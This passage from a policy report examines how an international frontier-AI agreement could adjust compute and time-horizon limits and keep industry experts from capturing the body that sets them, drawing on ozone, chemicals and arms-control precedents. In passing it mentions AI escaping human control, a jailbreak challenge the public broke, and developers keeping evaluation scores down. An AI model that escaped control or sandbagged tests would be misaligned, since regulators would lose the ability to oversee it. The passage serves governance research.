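In those cases, speed matters a lot. Halving a limit from 40 hours to 20 catches the leading developer one doubling, or 3.6 months, earlier. If the body proposes the change when that developer reaches 20 hours and the procedure takes a year, the developer will have passed the old limit more than eight months before the new one takes effect. The change would then affect only developers further behind. A change that takes a year would have to cut the limit more than tenfold to affect the leader.

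### Tightening and loosening

If a limit is too strict, the parties can usually raise it later, after developers have lost some time and money. A limit that is too loose may lead to models that nobody can take back, especially if a developer has published them or thieves have copied them. This is a good reason to make limits quick to tighten and slow to loosen. The Montreal Protocol expressly allows stricter national measures, so a party needs nobody's permission to tighten its own rules.

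A procedure that mostly tightens thresholds will worry states that expect to benefit from AI, and they may refuse to sign. The body should therefore have to consider loosening the threshold at every review and publish its reasons if it advises against doing so.

The parties also have to decide whether a new threshold applies to existing models. New rules on a ship's structure normally apply only to ships whose construction begins after the rules take effect, because rebuilding a hull is expensive. A developer could make a similar argument for exempting a model it has already trained. It may be reasonable to let people keep using that model for ordinary work, but letting the developer keep using it to automate its own research would defeat the purpose of the example clause.

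### When to relax a limit

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines what should have to happen before the parties relax a limit on training compute. It assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, and that no party can physically stop another from breaking the agreement. It surveys nuclear arms treaties, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the biological weapons treaty, the Paris climate agreement and the ozone treaties. None of these agreements specifies what would show that it had achieved its purpose and could end, and they mostly explain how a state can leave.

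Finke rates seven possible approaches on four qualities, including accuracy and verifiability. A condition is accurate if it tracks the real risk even when companies or governments try to game it, and verifiable if everyone can tell when the parties have met it.

| Approach | Accuracy | Verifiability | Respect for sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for relaxing the limit | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
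| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness, such as safety research | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Leave the condition for later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Finke considers accuracy the most important quality, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Only progress in preparedness rates high on accuracy, and nobody has yet turned it into a reliable test. The paper describes one attempt to show that a system resists misuse. In 3,000 hours, no tester got harmful answers to all ten test questions. After the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Parties that had relaxed a limit because of the first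 result would have done so too early.

Finke therefore recommends setting the condition later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A party could leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. Finke would drop the right to leave if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of catching up.

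Giving experts time to work out the conditions makes sense because there is so little evidence to base them on today. But the agreement ends after five years unless the parties extend it, so a party that wants to escape the limit can reject every condition and wait. Finke also acknowledges that developers who expect no renewal could spend the final period preparing to expand. It would be safer for the limit to continue until the parties agree on a condition, although some states may insist on an end date before they sign.

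A fixed compute limit would also loosen by itself in the meantime. If efficiency kept improving 2.8-fold a year, a developer at the limit after five years could match what once took

2.8⁵ ≈ 172

times as much. The parties would have relaxed the agreement considerably without ever deciding to.

If the agreement also allows adjustments, a party that disliked a tighter limit could withdraw before it applied, because withdrawal takes four months and a Montreal-style adjustment becomes binding six months after notification. The extraordinary-events requirement may not prevent this, because states often disagree about whether a withdrawal was justified, as they still do about North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The simplest solution is to have tighter limits take effect in less time than it takes to withdraw.

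### Emergency changes, reviews and automatic tightening

An emergency change that lapses after thirty days, as in Scher and colleagues' draft, ends too soon if the parties need three months to decide. The limit would fall, return to its old level when the change lapsed, and perhaps fall again once the parties decided, so developers would have a reason to wait for the lapse. An emergency change should last slightly longer than the ordinary procedure takes. To prevent abuse, the body should be able to use emergency changes only to tighten a threshold, and should need new evidence to issue the same change twice.

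Reviews on fixed dates address a different problem, that nobody starts the procedure. They work only if a default takes effect when the parties fail to decide. For compute limits, the default could be automatic tightening. The lower of the two compute thresholds, which only determines who must take a short test, could fall by a factor of 1.7 every six months, to match a yearly gain of about 2.8, unless the parties voted to keep it. Anyone who wanted to keep the old number would have to persuade the others.

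Halving the threshold every year would not suit a time-horizon limit. Completing a 40-hour task demonstrates the same capability even as algorithms improve, and yearly halving would cut a 40-hour limit to 5 hours after three years, well below what ordinary coding assistants can already do. A time-horizon limit should stay where it is until the body finds evidence against it.

### A calendar for the example clause

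The example clause could combine features of these procedures. A change would bind every party, as a Montreal adjustment does. It would take effect unless more than a third of the parties objected, as under tacit acceptance, but in weeks rather than years. Owners of ships and factories need long notice because they have to rebuild them, whereas a developer can pause a training run in a day. Governments may need longer to change their own laws, so each should pass a law beforehand that refers to whatever limit is in force at the time.

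Suppose that the agreement is in force by mid-2027 and that a developer must halt, or have agreed safeguards in place, once the central estimate of a model's time horizon reaches 40 hours. The parties chose 40 because they believed that such a model could do about half of AI research. Then the body learns that it was wrong:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2027 | The body finishes testing models on a sample of developers' real tasks. With newly available tools, models that score 30 hours already do half of the work. |
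| 8 September | The body publishes its evidence and proposes a limit of 30 hours. An emergency limit of 30 hours takes effect for 120 days. |
| 8 October | Parties and developers must send in any contrary evidence by this date. |
| 18 October | The body answers the evidence and issues a final proposal. Parties have 60 days to object. |
| 17 December | The objection period ends. The parties have accepted the change unless more than a third of them objected. |
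| 6 January 2028 | The emergency limit expires and the permanent limit of 30 hours replaces it. |
| 6 July 2028 | The body must publish a review that recommends lowering, keeping or raising the limit. |

The new limit applies a week after the finding and becomes permanent after about four months. If more than a third of the parties object, the limit returns to 40 hours on 6 January. A Montreal-style adjustment proposed on 8 September 2027 would normally take effect no earlier than September 2028, and a change as slow as the Novichok one would take effect at the end of April 2029.

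Suppose instead that the July review finds that models scoring 30 hours do only a third of real research. This could happen if the gap between tests and real work, which Naam argues is widening, keeps growing. The body proposes going back to 40 hours, but this time the limit doesn't change immediately. A second team repeats the measurement by 6 September 2028, the parties vote by 6 October, and if two-thirds approve, the higher limit applies from 6 January 2029. Developers would spend six months under a limit that was probably too strict. If the parties find that too long, they could shorten the three months between the vote and the change, since two teams would already have measured the same thing.

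## Using industry experts without letting them set the rules

A body that can change a limit within a week needs people who know how companies train, test and use frontier models. Many of those people work for the companies the limit would bind. Without their help, the body might write a rule with a loophole that any engineer at a developer would have spotted. But if these experts make the decisions, the companies regain the control over definitions that the agreement was supposed to take from them. The Montreal Protocol has relied on industry experts for decades, and its record gives some support both to involving them and to excluding them.

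### TEAP's conflict rules

The parties adopted TEAP's current rules in 2012, and the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8* reproduces them. The parties appoint only the panel. Most of the experts sit on the committees below it, and the co-chairs of those committees choose them in consultation with TEAP and the experts' governments. The rules allow industry employees to serve and call for a balance among members' different "perspectives and affiliations".

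Under these rules, a conflict of interest is a current interest of an expert, their partner or a dependant that a reasonable person would think significantly impairs the expert's objectivity, or appears to. An interest that gives someone an unfair advantage also counts. Every year, members must declare their jobs, consultancies, shares, patents, research grants, any advice they give to governments, and who pays for their participation. They must report any changes within 30 days. A member may withhold information for reasons such as commercial confidentiality, but must then say so and stay out of all work on related topics.

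The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Members* makes experts' declarations of interest public. Takeshi Eriguchi, a co-chair of the committee on medical and chemical uses, declared in December 2024 that he was a senior manager at AGC, "which manufactures HCFCs, HFCs, HFEs, HCFOs and HFOs", and that AGC funded his participation. The treaty restricts HCFCs and HFCs, and HFOs are among their replacements. Daniel Verdonik, a co-chair of the fire suppression committee, declared shares in his employer, a consulting firm that works on alternatives to halons. An industry coalition provided part of his funding. These declarations don't suggest that either man has acted improperly, but readers can use them to decide which parts of a report to check.

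If a possible conflict of interest arises, the member and the co-chairs first try to settle it by talking. They can consult a small group of diplomats who chair the parties' meetings, and TEAP can ask for an outside mediator. If that fails, TEAP's other members vote, and three-quarters of them must agree to exclude the member from a defined area of work. For an ordinary committee member, the committee's co-chairs decide, and the member can appeal to TEAP. The exclusion may cover both the discussion and the decision, or only the decision, and the excluded expert can still answer colleagues' questions.

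This leaves the final decision with people who may have similar ties and will have to keep working with the person concerned. Oddly, it also takes more votes to exclude a member from one topic than to dismiss them altogether. On a panel of 20, exclusion would take 15 of the other 19 votes, while dismissal, which needs a two-thirds majority, would take only 14.

The negotiators disagreed about whether strong opinions could amount to a conflict of interest. UNEP's *Draft decision on the terms of reference* (2012) included an option under which they sometimes could, but under the final rules they do not. An AI body should probably follow the final rules, since most people who know enough about AI risk to serve on it have already taken a public position.

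The parties' earlier rules, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVIII/19*, defined conflicts more narrowly. An interest counted only if it "would influence the expert's work", not if it merely created the appearance of bias. But the earlier rules also required TEAP to publish a yearly account of the conflicts that had come up and how it had resolved them. The 2012 rules dropped this requirement and made the diplomats' advice confidential. Outsiders can therefore see what the experts have declared but not how often anyone has stood aside because of it, and an AI body should publish both.

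### The methyl bromide exemptions

The main argument for including industry experts is that they can show that a substitute works. In the early 1990s, engineers from electronics companies served on TEAP's committee for solvents. Their companies had used CFC-113, an ozone-depleting chemical, to clean circuit boards, and some were already replacing it with water-based cleaning or with soldering methods that made cleaning unnecessary. Other manufacturers had more reason to believe an engineer who had made the change than a government official who said it was possible.

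Methyl bromide is a less encouraging case. Growers used this toxic, ozone-depleting pesticide to clear the soil before planting strawberries, tomatoes and other crops. In 1997 governments agreed that developed countries would phase it out by 2005, with exemptions for "critical uses". According to *A Bit of Good News for the Ozone Layer*, an article by the American environmental group NRDC, governments and observers expected these exemptions to be tiny. One of TEAP's committees assessed the requests for exemptions and advised the parties.

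Pesticide Action Network, which campaigns against hazardous pesticides, reported that 16 countries requested exemptions for 14,000 tons of methyl bromide for 2005, with the United States alone accounting for about 9,500 tons. In August 2005, the American government allowed growers to use another 611 tonnes from stocks, under EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2005). The only exemption for 2025 was for Canadian strawberry plants, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*.

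| Year | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Exemptions that countries requested | 14,000 tons |
| 2005 | Extra American use from stocks | 611 tonnes |
| 2025 | Exemption that the parties approved, for Canada | 2.85 tonnes |
| 2026 | New requests | None |

The first figure covers requests and the third an approval, so they are not strictly comparable, but the fall is several thousandfold.

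Critics focus on the early years. The sociologist Brian Gareau (2010) argued that industry interests largely dominated the representation of civil society in ozone politics, especially when the science was uncertain. In November 2003, a representative of the Natural Resources Defense Council told the parties that the committee itself had reported inadequate support for two-thirds of the American request. At a special meeting the following March, the committee recommended granting the exemptions. It may have received better evidence in between, but critics understandably suspected political pressure.

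They also objected to how the committee measured feasibility. *Retrospective evaluation of costs associated with methyl bromide critical use exemptions* quotes its 2010 guidance, under which an alternative was not financially feasible if it reduced a grower's gross margin by more than about 15 to 20%. An alternative that cut a farm's gross margin from $10,000 to $7,900 per hectare would therefore fail. Gareau and a co-author had already criticised the committee for focusing on effects on industry. The parties had written the general criteria for exemptions, so the committee could not ignore growers' costs. But no chemist or agronomist can determine how much income a grower should give up to protect the ozone layer, and putting a percentage in technical guidance makes that choice look like a technical finding.

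Growers said they had no good alternative to methyl bromide, and Vegetable Growers News' *Phase-Out Continues; Critical Use Exemptions Continue* (2007) reported that many producers of tomatoes, peppers and strawberries could not find one. Yet growers in Europe and Australia had switched quickly, according to NRDC. Differences in soil, pests and local pesticide rules may explain part of this, but the exemptions probably do too. UC Santa Cruz (2016) reported its researcher Julie Guthman's view that California's strawberry industry fell behind in developing substitutes because growers felt they did not need any. *Moving away from methyl bromide* (2012) compared predictions about California's strawberry fields with what happened as the exemptions shrank, and found that events had contradicted the industry's claims.

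The exemptions eventually ended, which would be surprising if growers had controlled the process. In TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026), the committee noted that about 8,000 tonnes of methyl bromide were still used in 2024 to treat traded goods for pests, a use the treaty does not restrict. It advised the parties to consider limiting part of this exemption because safer alternatives worked at least as well. In early 2025, the committee's co-chairs were a university researcher and an independent consultant, who had both spent years working on alternatives.

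Industry experts seem to have been most useful when their employers could gain from the change, and industry's forecasts least reliable when it stood to lose. This is a problem for frontier AI because nobody sells a substitute for a model that the rules forbid, whereas a chemical company that lost sales of one refrigerant could sell its replacement. A developer might welcome a limit that hurts its rivals more, or one that its own safeguards already satisfy. But if a limit stops every leading company, their employees would all have a financial reason to prefer a looser one.

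### Stricter rules in Europe

The EU bars current employees of AI providers, however expert, from the scientific panel that advises its AI Office. Applicants for the 60 places had to "remain independent of any AI provider", according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). Members need a doctorate or equivalent experience and serve renewable two-year terms.

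A panel that excludes company employees still needs to check its other members for conflicts of interest. An academic may have a grant from a developer, or a partner who works for one. In its *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, asked the Commission to publish members' declarations of interest within two weeks. It also asked that the panel consult industry, among others, when preparing its opinions. These requests are fairly compatible, because a company can give evidence without having a vote.

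The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which assesses chemicals for the EU, has much more detailed rules. Under ECHA's *Prevention and Management of potential Conflicts of Interest* (2026), in force since January, members of its committees declare most interests from the past five years as well as current ones. TEAP's rules cover only current interests. The chair of each committee then sorts every interest into one of three levels:

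- **Level A** is for interests that don't matter to the committee's work, and has no consequences.
- **Level B** is for interests that might matter in a particular case, such as a modest research grant. The chair checks them against the agenda before each meeting and decides whether the member can take part.
- **Level C** is for interests that bring a fixed restriction. A member who worked for or advised a company cannot vote on its legal rights or obligations for five years afterwards. The same applies after a company has provided more than a quarter of a member's research budget.

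An ECHA committee member with more than €10,000 invested in a company cannot vote on matters that concern the company until they sell the investment. An investment that large rules out appointment to some committees. ECHA says it cannot ban all investments because chemicals are so widely used that almost any manufacturer might fall under its rules.

As a last resort, the agency also makes an exception for rare expertise by letting its committees hear a member with a conflict of interest as an "expert witness", who answers questions but does not vote. Lobby groups and companies may attend some meetings as observers, and don't have to declare an interest because everyone knows whom they represent.

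ECHA's five-year period would be hard to apply to AI. In December 2026 it would cover anyone who had left a developer since December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT appeared. People who left earlier have never worked there on anything like its present models. The restriction applies only to votes about the former employer, but a compute threshold or a definition of "AI research" affects every leading developer at once, so a former employee of any of them would have a conflict on most of the important votes. TEAP can exclude a fire suppression expert from one decision and still use them for the rest of the year, but a body that deals only with a handful of companies would find this harder.

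Many former employees will still have a financial tie, but for those who don't, a shorter period, perhaps two years, would be more practical.

### Shares, job offers and access

AI companies often pay staff partly in shares, which people keep after they leave. Suppose a former employee holds €2 million of shares in a developer, and a strict limit would reduce the company's value by 5%. A vote for the limit would cost that person €100,000. Someone with €10,000 of shares, the largest holding that ECHA disregards, would lose €500. Members should sell large holdings where they can. If they can't, as may happen with shares in a private company, the body should treat the shares like a current job at the company.

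TEAP and ECHA both generally exempt shares that experts hold through diversified funds. This is reasonable for chemicals but less so for AI, because a few technology companies make up a large part of many share indexes. If a fifth of a €500,000 pension were in companies that depend heavily on AI, the expert would have €100,000 invested in them, ten times ECHA's limit for direct holdings. Barring everyone with a pension would be absurd, but the body could ask members to disclose large holdings of this kind and offer them a fund that excludes those companies.

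Job offers are harder to deal with because the interest lies in the future. TEAP's rules treat a job application as a conflict only once the expert has made it. ECHA also asks about standing offers and rights to return to a former employer. Neither approach covers an academic who expects a developer to offer several times their salary once their term ends. The body could require voting members to wait a year before joining a company they have judged, and pay them during that year if necessary. Some good candidates would still refuse to serve on those terms.

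Experts may also be biased against their employer's rivals. If one developer's employee helps decide that a competitor's model has crossed a threshold, the decision could delay that competitor by months. ECHA tries to account for members' interests in rival products. For AI, a rule that only kept experts out of decisions about their own employer would not address this bias.

Independent evaluators may have none of these ties and still depend on the companies for access. METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example, needed the company's agreement. An evaluator that publishes an unwelcome result risks getting less time, an older model or no further invitation, and it knows this even if the company makes no threat. Disclosing the dependence does little to help, since readers can't tell what the evaluator would have written if its access had been secure. A legal right of access for the body would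 remove most of the pressure and would also protect outside evaluators working under the body's authority.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

A company can also pay for a test of its own models. In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems that could take specialists hours or days. The best models then solved about 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25%. At about the same time, Epoch AI revised its paper to acknowledge that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was involved.

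Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, replied to the criticism in January 2025. He said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the time o3 was announced, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch AI was also withholding part of the material from OpenAI so it could check results independently.

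There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. When Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, but this doesn't show cheating either, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version, possibly with more computing power and on a somewhat different set of problems. But outsiders had to take a great deal on trust, including an unwritten promise.

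Hidden problems help, but a small set can detect only a large advantage. Epoch AI's hidden set had about 50 problems. If a model solves a quarter of 50 problems, the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 50) ≈ 0.12

or 12 percentage points either way. A model that scored 25% on problems its developer had seen and 10% on the hidden ones would look suspicious. One that scored 25% and 20% would not, even if the difference were real.

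Epoch AI probably could not have paid for so many original problems without a sponsor, and OpenAI had an ordinary reason to want a hard test. A technical body could accept industry money for tests on stricter terms. It would own the problems, keep the solutions from every developer and name the funder when it published the test. Before the problem writers agreed to take part, it would also have to tell them who was paying.

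### Who pays the experts

TEAP does not pay its experts. Its members can spend up to half their working time on the panel, and in practice somebody else pays for that time. If twenty members spent half their time on it, the parties would get the work of ten full-time specialists for little more than the cost of travel and meetings.

In its May 2026 report, TEAP warned that this arrangement was under strain. Some companies no longer pay for travel or allow time off for meetings, and some governments nominate experts without covering their costs. Several committees have lost important members through retirement or lack of support. Online meetings are cheaper, but TEAP finds it harder to debate fully or build trust that way, especially with new members. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that when Barbados asked two months later how many experts from developed countries needed financial help,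 TEAP had no estimate.

The experts' declarations show who employs them and who funds their participation. In early 2025 Adam Chattaway, a co-chair of the fire suppression committee, worked for Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft fire suppression systems and was the main funder of his participation. By January 2026 he had retired. In the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Replenishment Task Force (Decision XXXVII/6) Members*, he listed his funding sources as the British government, the secretariat and, "where necessary, my own personal funds".

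Unpaid service can therefore bias the membership even if every expert is honest. The people who can most easily afford to take part are those whose employers have a reason to send them. An AI company would gladly release an engineer for half the year to help write the rules on compute thresholds. A university might not release a lecturer, and a small non-profit might have nobody to spare.

Paying for the experts' time would cost more than the ozone panels do, but not much by the standards of the AI industry. Forty half-time experts at a full-time rate of $400,000 (an invented figure) would cost

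40 × 0.5 × $400,000 = $8 million

a year. Governments could pay this directly, or charge every developer above a certain size a fixed fee. A fee would still mean that companies paid for their own supervision, but it would differ from OpenAI's arrangement with Epoch AI in an important way. No company could choose the experts it paid for, attach conditions to the money or withdraw it after a bad result.

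### Exclusion, recusal or separate chambers

The designer has roughly three options. The body can exclude everyone with a current tie to a developer, as the EU's panel does. It can admit people with such ties, publish their interests and have them stand aside when a conflict arises, as TEAP does. Or it can divide the work between two chambers, where industry experts help the first gather evidence but are excluded from the second, which decides what the evidence means.

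| Arrangement | What the body gains | How companies could still influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Full exclusion | Decisions that outsiders can trust more easily | By choosing what information to send, which members may lack the experience to question |
| Disclosure and recusal | Current, practical knowledge in every discussion | Through colleagues who are reluctant to exclude one another, and through general rules on which almost every industry member has a conflict |
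| Separate chambers | The same knowledge, without industry votes | By shaping the evidence and the options before the second chamber sees them |

A minority of industry members can have a lot of power if they vote together. Suppose that a panel of 15 decides by simple majority and that five of its members work for developers. If all five oppose a stricter limit, the limit needs votes from eight of the other ten members, in effect an 80% majority among them. If the panel decides by consensus, a single industry member can block it. A consensus rule would be much more dangerous in a body whose findings bind the parties than in TEAP, which works by consensus but only gives advice.

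Fully excluding industry experts works best for deciding whether a particular company's model has met an indicator. The tests and the rule already exist by then, so the decision requires care and honesty more than inside knowledge. Exclusion works less well for designing the tests, because someone who has recently trained a frontier model is more likely than an outsider to know, for instance, that a developer could keep a score down by testing the model with poor tools.

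Two separate chambers seem the best choice for setting definitions, test methods and new limits. Company engineers could sit in the first chamber, where they would propose tests, point out loopholes and submit data, but they would not see the test problems. The second chamber would consist of experts with no current industry ties. It would vote by majority and have to publish an answer to each serious technical objection. ECHA's expert witnesses and TEAP's rule that excluded members may answer questions apply the same idea on a smaller scale. The calendar for changing the example clause's limit already includes a month for contrary evidence, so a hearing before the second chamber need not slow the procedure.

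The main risk is that the second chamber merely approves what it receives. If the first offers limits of 40, 50 and 60 hours, the second may never consider 20. The second chamber therefore needs its own small technical staff, with the power to repeat important measurements and request options the first chamber has not proposed. Those staff will need much the same skills as the engineers they are checking, and the companies will try to hire them.

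## Disputed meanings and blocked decisions

Even a carefully chosen panel of experts cannot make governments agree on what a term covers, or act on a finding they accept. American and Soviet officials spent decades arguing over the terms of their arms treaties. Under a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, a few countries have blocked action on asbestos since 2006, although all the parties agreed that it met the treaty's criteria.

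### Private talks about missile defence

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range nuclear missiles. The two governments set up the Standing Consultative Commission to handle questions about this treaty and a companion agreement on offensive weapons. Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers, who met in Geneva at least twice a year. The commission had no judge or independent experts. Its rules allowed it to publish its proceedings only if both commissioners agreed.

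The American commissioner, Robert Buchheim, and his predecessor, Sidney Graybeal, defended this secrecy at a closed hearing of the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, later published as *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). Graybeal argued that privacy let the two sides clear up an ambiguous event before outsiders concluded that the agreements were failing.

One such event involved the radar of the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile. The treaty banned testing air defences "in an ABM mode" but did not define the phrase. In 1973 and 1974, American intelligence saw signs that the radar was tracking long-range missiles. This could have been a first step towards making the SA-5 a missile defence, or just a way to measure test flights precisely. Soviet officials denied any ABM testing and pointed out that the treaty allowed radars to serve as measuring instruments. The tracking stopped soon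 after the United States raised the matter.

The commission agreed on a definition in November 1978, six years after the treaty was signed. The full text was still secret in 2000, but *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (1978) gives some of the details. Radars used only as instruments in weapons tests were exempt. Among these, phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, could stand only at agreed test ranges if their "potential" exceeded three million. Potential is a radar's average power in watts times its antenna area in square metres, so a radar with 40,000 watts and a 100-square-metre antenna would exceed the limit, with a potential of four million. A missile that merely passed through a radar's field of view did not count as tracked.

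Both sides began using the definition on the day the commissioners initialled it, without waiting for ratification. In June 1985 the Standing Consultative Commission (1985) closed another gap. Each side promised that, while air defence equipment was operating at a test range, it would not launch long-range missiles towards the range or ABM interceptors from it.

The commission could do less about a term that one side had refused to define. The companion agreement banned converting launchers for "light" missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones. On the last day of negotiations, the United States announced its own definition of "heavy", which the Soviet side rejected. The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, a much larger "light" missile. American officials complained in 1975 but had to concede that the deployment was not a violation. The two governments agreed on weight limits in a 1979 treaty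 that never came into force.

### Strategic or short-range?

The ABM Treaty restricted defences against "strategic" missiles but not against shorter-range ones, and it did not define the boundary between them. One Soviet submarine missile that counted as strategic had a range of only 1,400 km. By the 1990s both parties had retired such missiles, while China had a regional missile with a range of 3,500 km. The United States wanted defences against regional missiles, especially after Iraq fired dozens at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991. If missiles with a range of 1,400 km still counted as strategic, the treaty might have restricted those defences too.

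The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* describes the talks that began in late 1993. The United States proposed that the treaty cover an interceptor only if it had demonstrated that it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 km per second. The line was sensible because the Chinese missile reached about 5 km per second and modern strategic missiles reached at least 7.

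Russia wanted the line at 3 km per second. It also wanted to count an interceptor's untested capabilities, because an American system might be able to stop Russian missiles even if it had never been tested against them.

Disarmament Diplomacy's *ABM Treaty Demarcation Agreement* (1997) records that the commission finished the talks at its 55th session in August 1997. Governments signed the texts that September. Interceptors with speeds up to 3 km per second were exempt if their test targets stayed within 5 km per second and a range of 3,500 km. The same target limits applied to faster interceptors, which the parties also agreed not to base in space. Nearly four years of talks had settled the easy cases. In the hardest ones, each country would decide for itself whether its faster systems complied with the treaty, although it had the most to gain from a generous reading.

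The agreements never took effect. President Clinton had promised to send them to the Senate, where many members thought the whole treaty was out of date. The United States withdrew from the treaty in June 2002. Because one party no longer wanted the treaty, a better definition would probably not have saved it.

An AI body will face the same argument about whether to count demonstrated or potential ability. If a limit applies only to what a model has demonstrated, its developer has a reason to avoid tests that might reveal more, while a limit on what the model could do leaves the parties arguing about tests that nobody has run. The simplest solution is to require the tests and have the body run them.

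### Radars, missiles and a red box

Political leaders also decide how much a technical finding matters. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) compares three disputes that ended very differently.

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union started building a large early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed such radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. Soviet officials claimed this one was for tracking objects in space, but Soviet representatives eventually conceded in the commission that it would do this poorly. In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle it. Both sides knew where the radar was and which way it faced. Gorbachev also wanted a new arms treaty, which the US Senate was unlikely to approve while the radar stood.

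The dispute over Russia's 9M729 cruise missile ended much worse. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The United States did not name the missile until late 2017 or publicly describe the alleged violation until November 2018, and it never gave Russia the evidence. The treaty's commission did not formally discuss the case until late 2016. The treaty ended in August 2019. The two governments never agreed on a set of facts, though Russia might have kept the missile even if they had.

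The third case caused little dispute. In 2007 Russia tested an existing missile with several warheads instead of one and declared it a new type. Under the START treaty, a new type had to look different from the old one. The parties agreed that a red-painted box on the missile's container was enough. This kept the treaty working, but it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads that the treaty would otherwise have prevented. Two governments that wanted to avoid a quarrel over AI could do something similar, for instance by agreeing that a slightly retrained model is a new system. Experts who do not work for either government should be free to say publicly when this happens.

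### Chrysotile asbestos

The Rotterdam Convention of 1998 covers trade in hazardous chemicals. Listing a chemical lets each country decide whether to accept imports of it and requires exporting countries to respect that decision, but does not ban the chemical. An expert committee checks each candidate against the treaty's criteria and recommends whether to list it.

The committee recommended chrysotile, or white asbestos, and in 2006 the parties agreed that it met the criteria. But the decision to list it requires unanimity, according to Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention’s list of hazardous substances*, and a few countries have always objected:

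| Meeting | Objectors |
|---|---|
| 2011 | Canada, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Ukraine and Vietnam, among others |
| 2017 | Belarus, India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Syria and Zimbabwe |
| 2023 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia and Zimbabwe |
| 2025 | Six countries |

The names of the objecting countries come from Insurance Journal (2011), the campaigning magazine Hazards, and *UN Convention Defiled* by the anti-asbestos campaigner Kazan-Allen. Only Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan appear on all three lists. Canada and Ukraine had dropped off by 2017, but this made no difference because other countries still objected.

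At the latest conference, in May 2025, the parties listed two of the ten chemicals before them. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) records that they deferred chrysotile and the other seven to the next conference. One of the seven was the pesticide chlorpyrifos, which Russia said did not meet the criteria. But the parties to the Stockholm Convention, meeting alongside, had just agreed to eliminate chlorpyrifos worldwide, with a long list of exemptions for particular crops and pests. The stricter measure may have passed because opponents could bargain over exemptions, whereas a Rotterdam listing is all or nothing.

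The objectors have some arguments beyond protecting their exports. Several developing countries worried that private certification schemes would reject crops grown with a pesticide once it was listed. Observers replied that the main schemes already classified the proposed chemicals as hazardous.

In 2023, reformers tried to get around the unanimity rule by proposing a new annex for chemicals that the experts had recommended but the parties had failed to list. Its rules would have bound only the countries that ratified it, so an asbestos exporter could have stayed out. The proposal fell just short of the three-quarters majority it needed.

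In 2025 Kazakhstan proposed dropping any item still unresolved after three meetings, but later withdrew the proposal. The rule would have rewarded countries for blocking items. Brazil wanted a permanent committee on the treaty's effectiveness. Opponents answered that the expert committee already worked well and that the trouble came from parties who rejected its advice. The conference settled for measures such as more training for the experts. It also put off deciding the treaty's voting rules until its next meeting, to be held in Panama City, tentatively on 19–30 April 2027 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

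The deadlock also affected the expert committee. Two countries blocked the nominations from Central and Eastern Europe, and too few delegates were present to overrule them, so the conference elected nobody from that region. An AI body could avoid this by letting members stay until their successors take office.

### Export controls since 2022

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, including Russia, keep common lists of goods to control. The arrangement is informal, and its members take all decisions by consensus, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls*.

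The research institute SIPRI reports that members have failed to adopt several major additions to the lists since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Removing Russia is not realistic. It would neither leave nor vote for its own removal, according to an analysis quoted by WorldECR (2024).

Other members began to adopt matching controls. In September 2024 the United States created a licence exemption for exports to countries with equivalent controls on certain new technologies, such as quantum computers and advanced chips. Eleven countries (nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia) had already introduced or announced similar controls, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*. By August 2026 the members' rules on quantum technology were largely the same but legally separate, according to The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial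 Strategy* (2026). Members had acted alone before, as when the United States loosened its computer limits in 2002, but this time a group coordinated to tighten controls.

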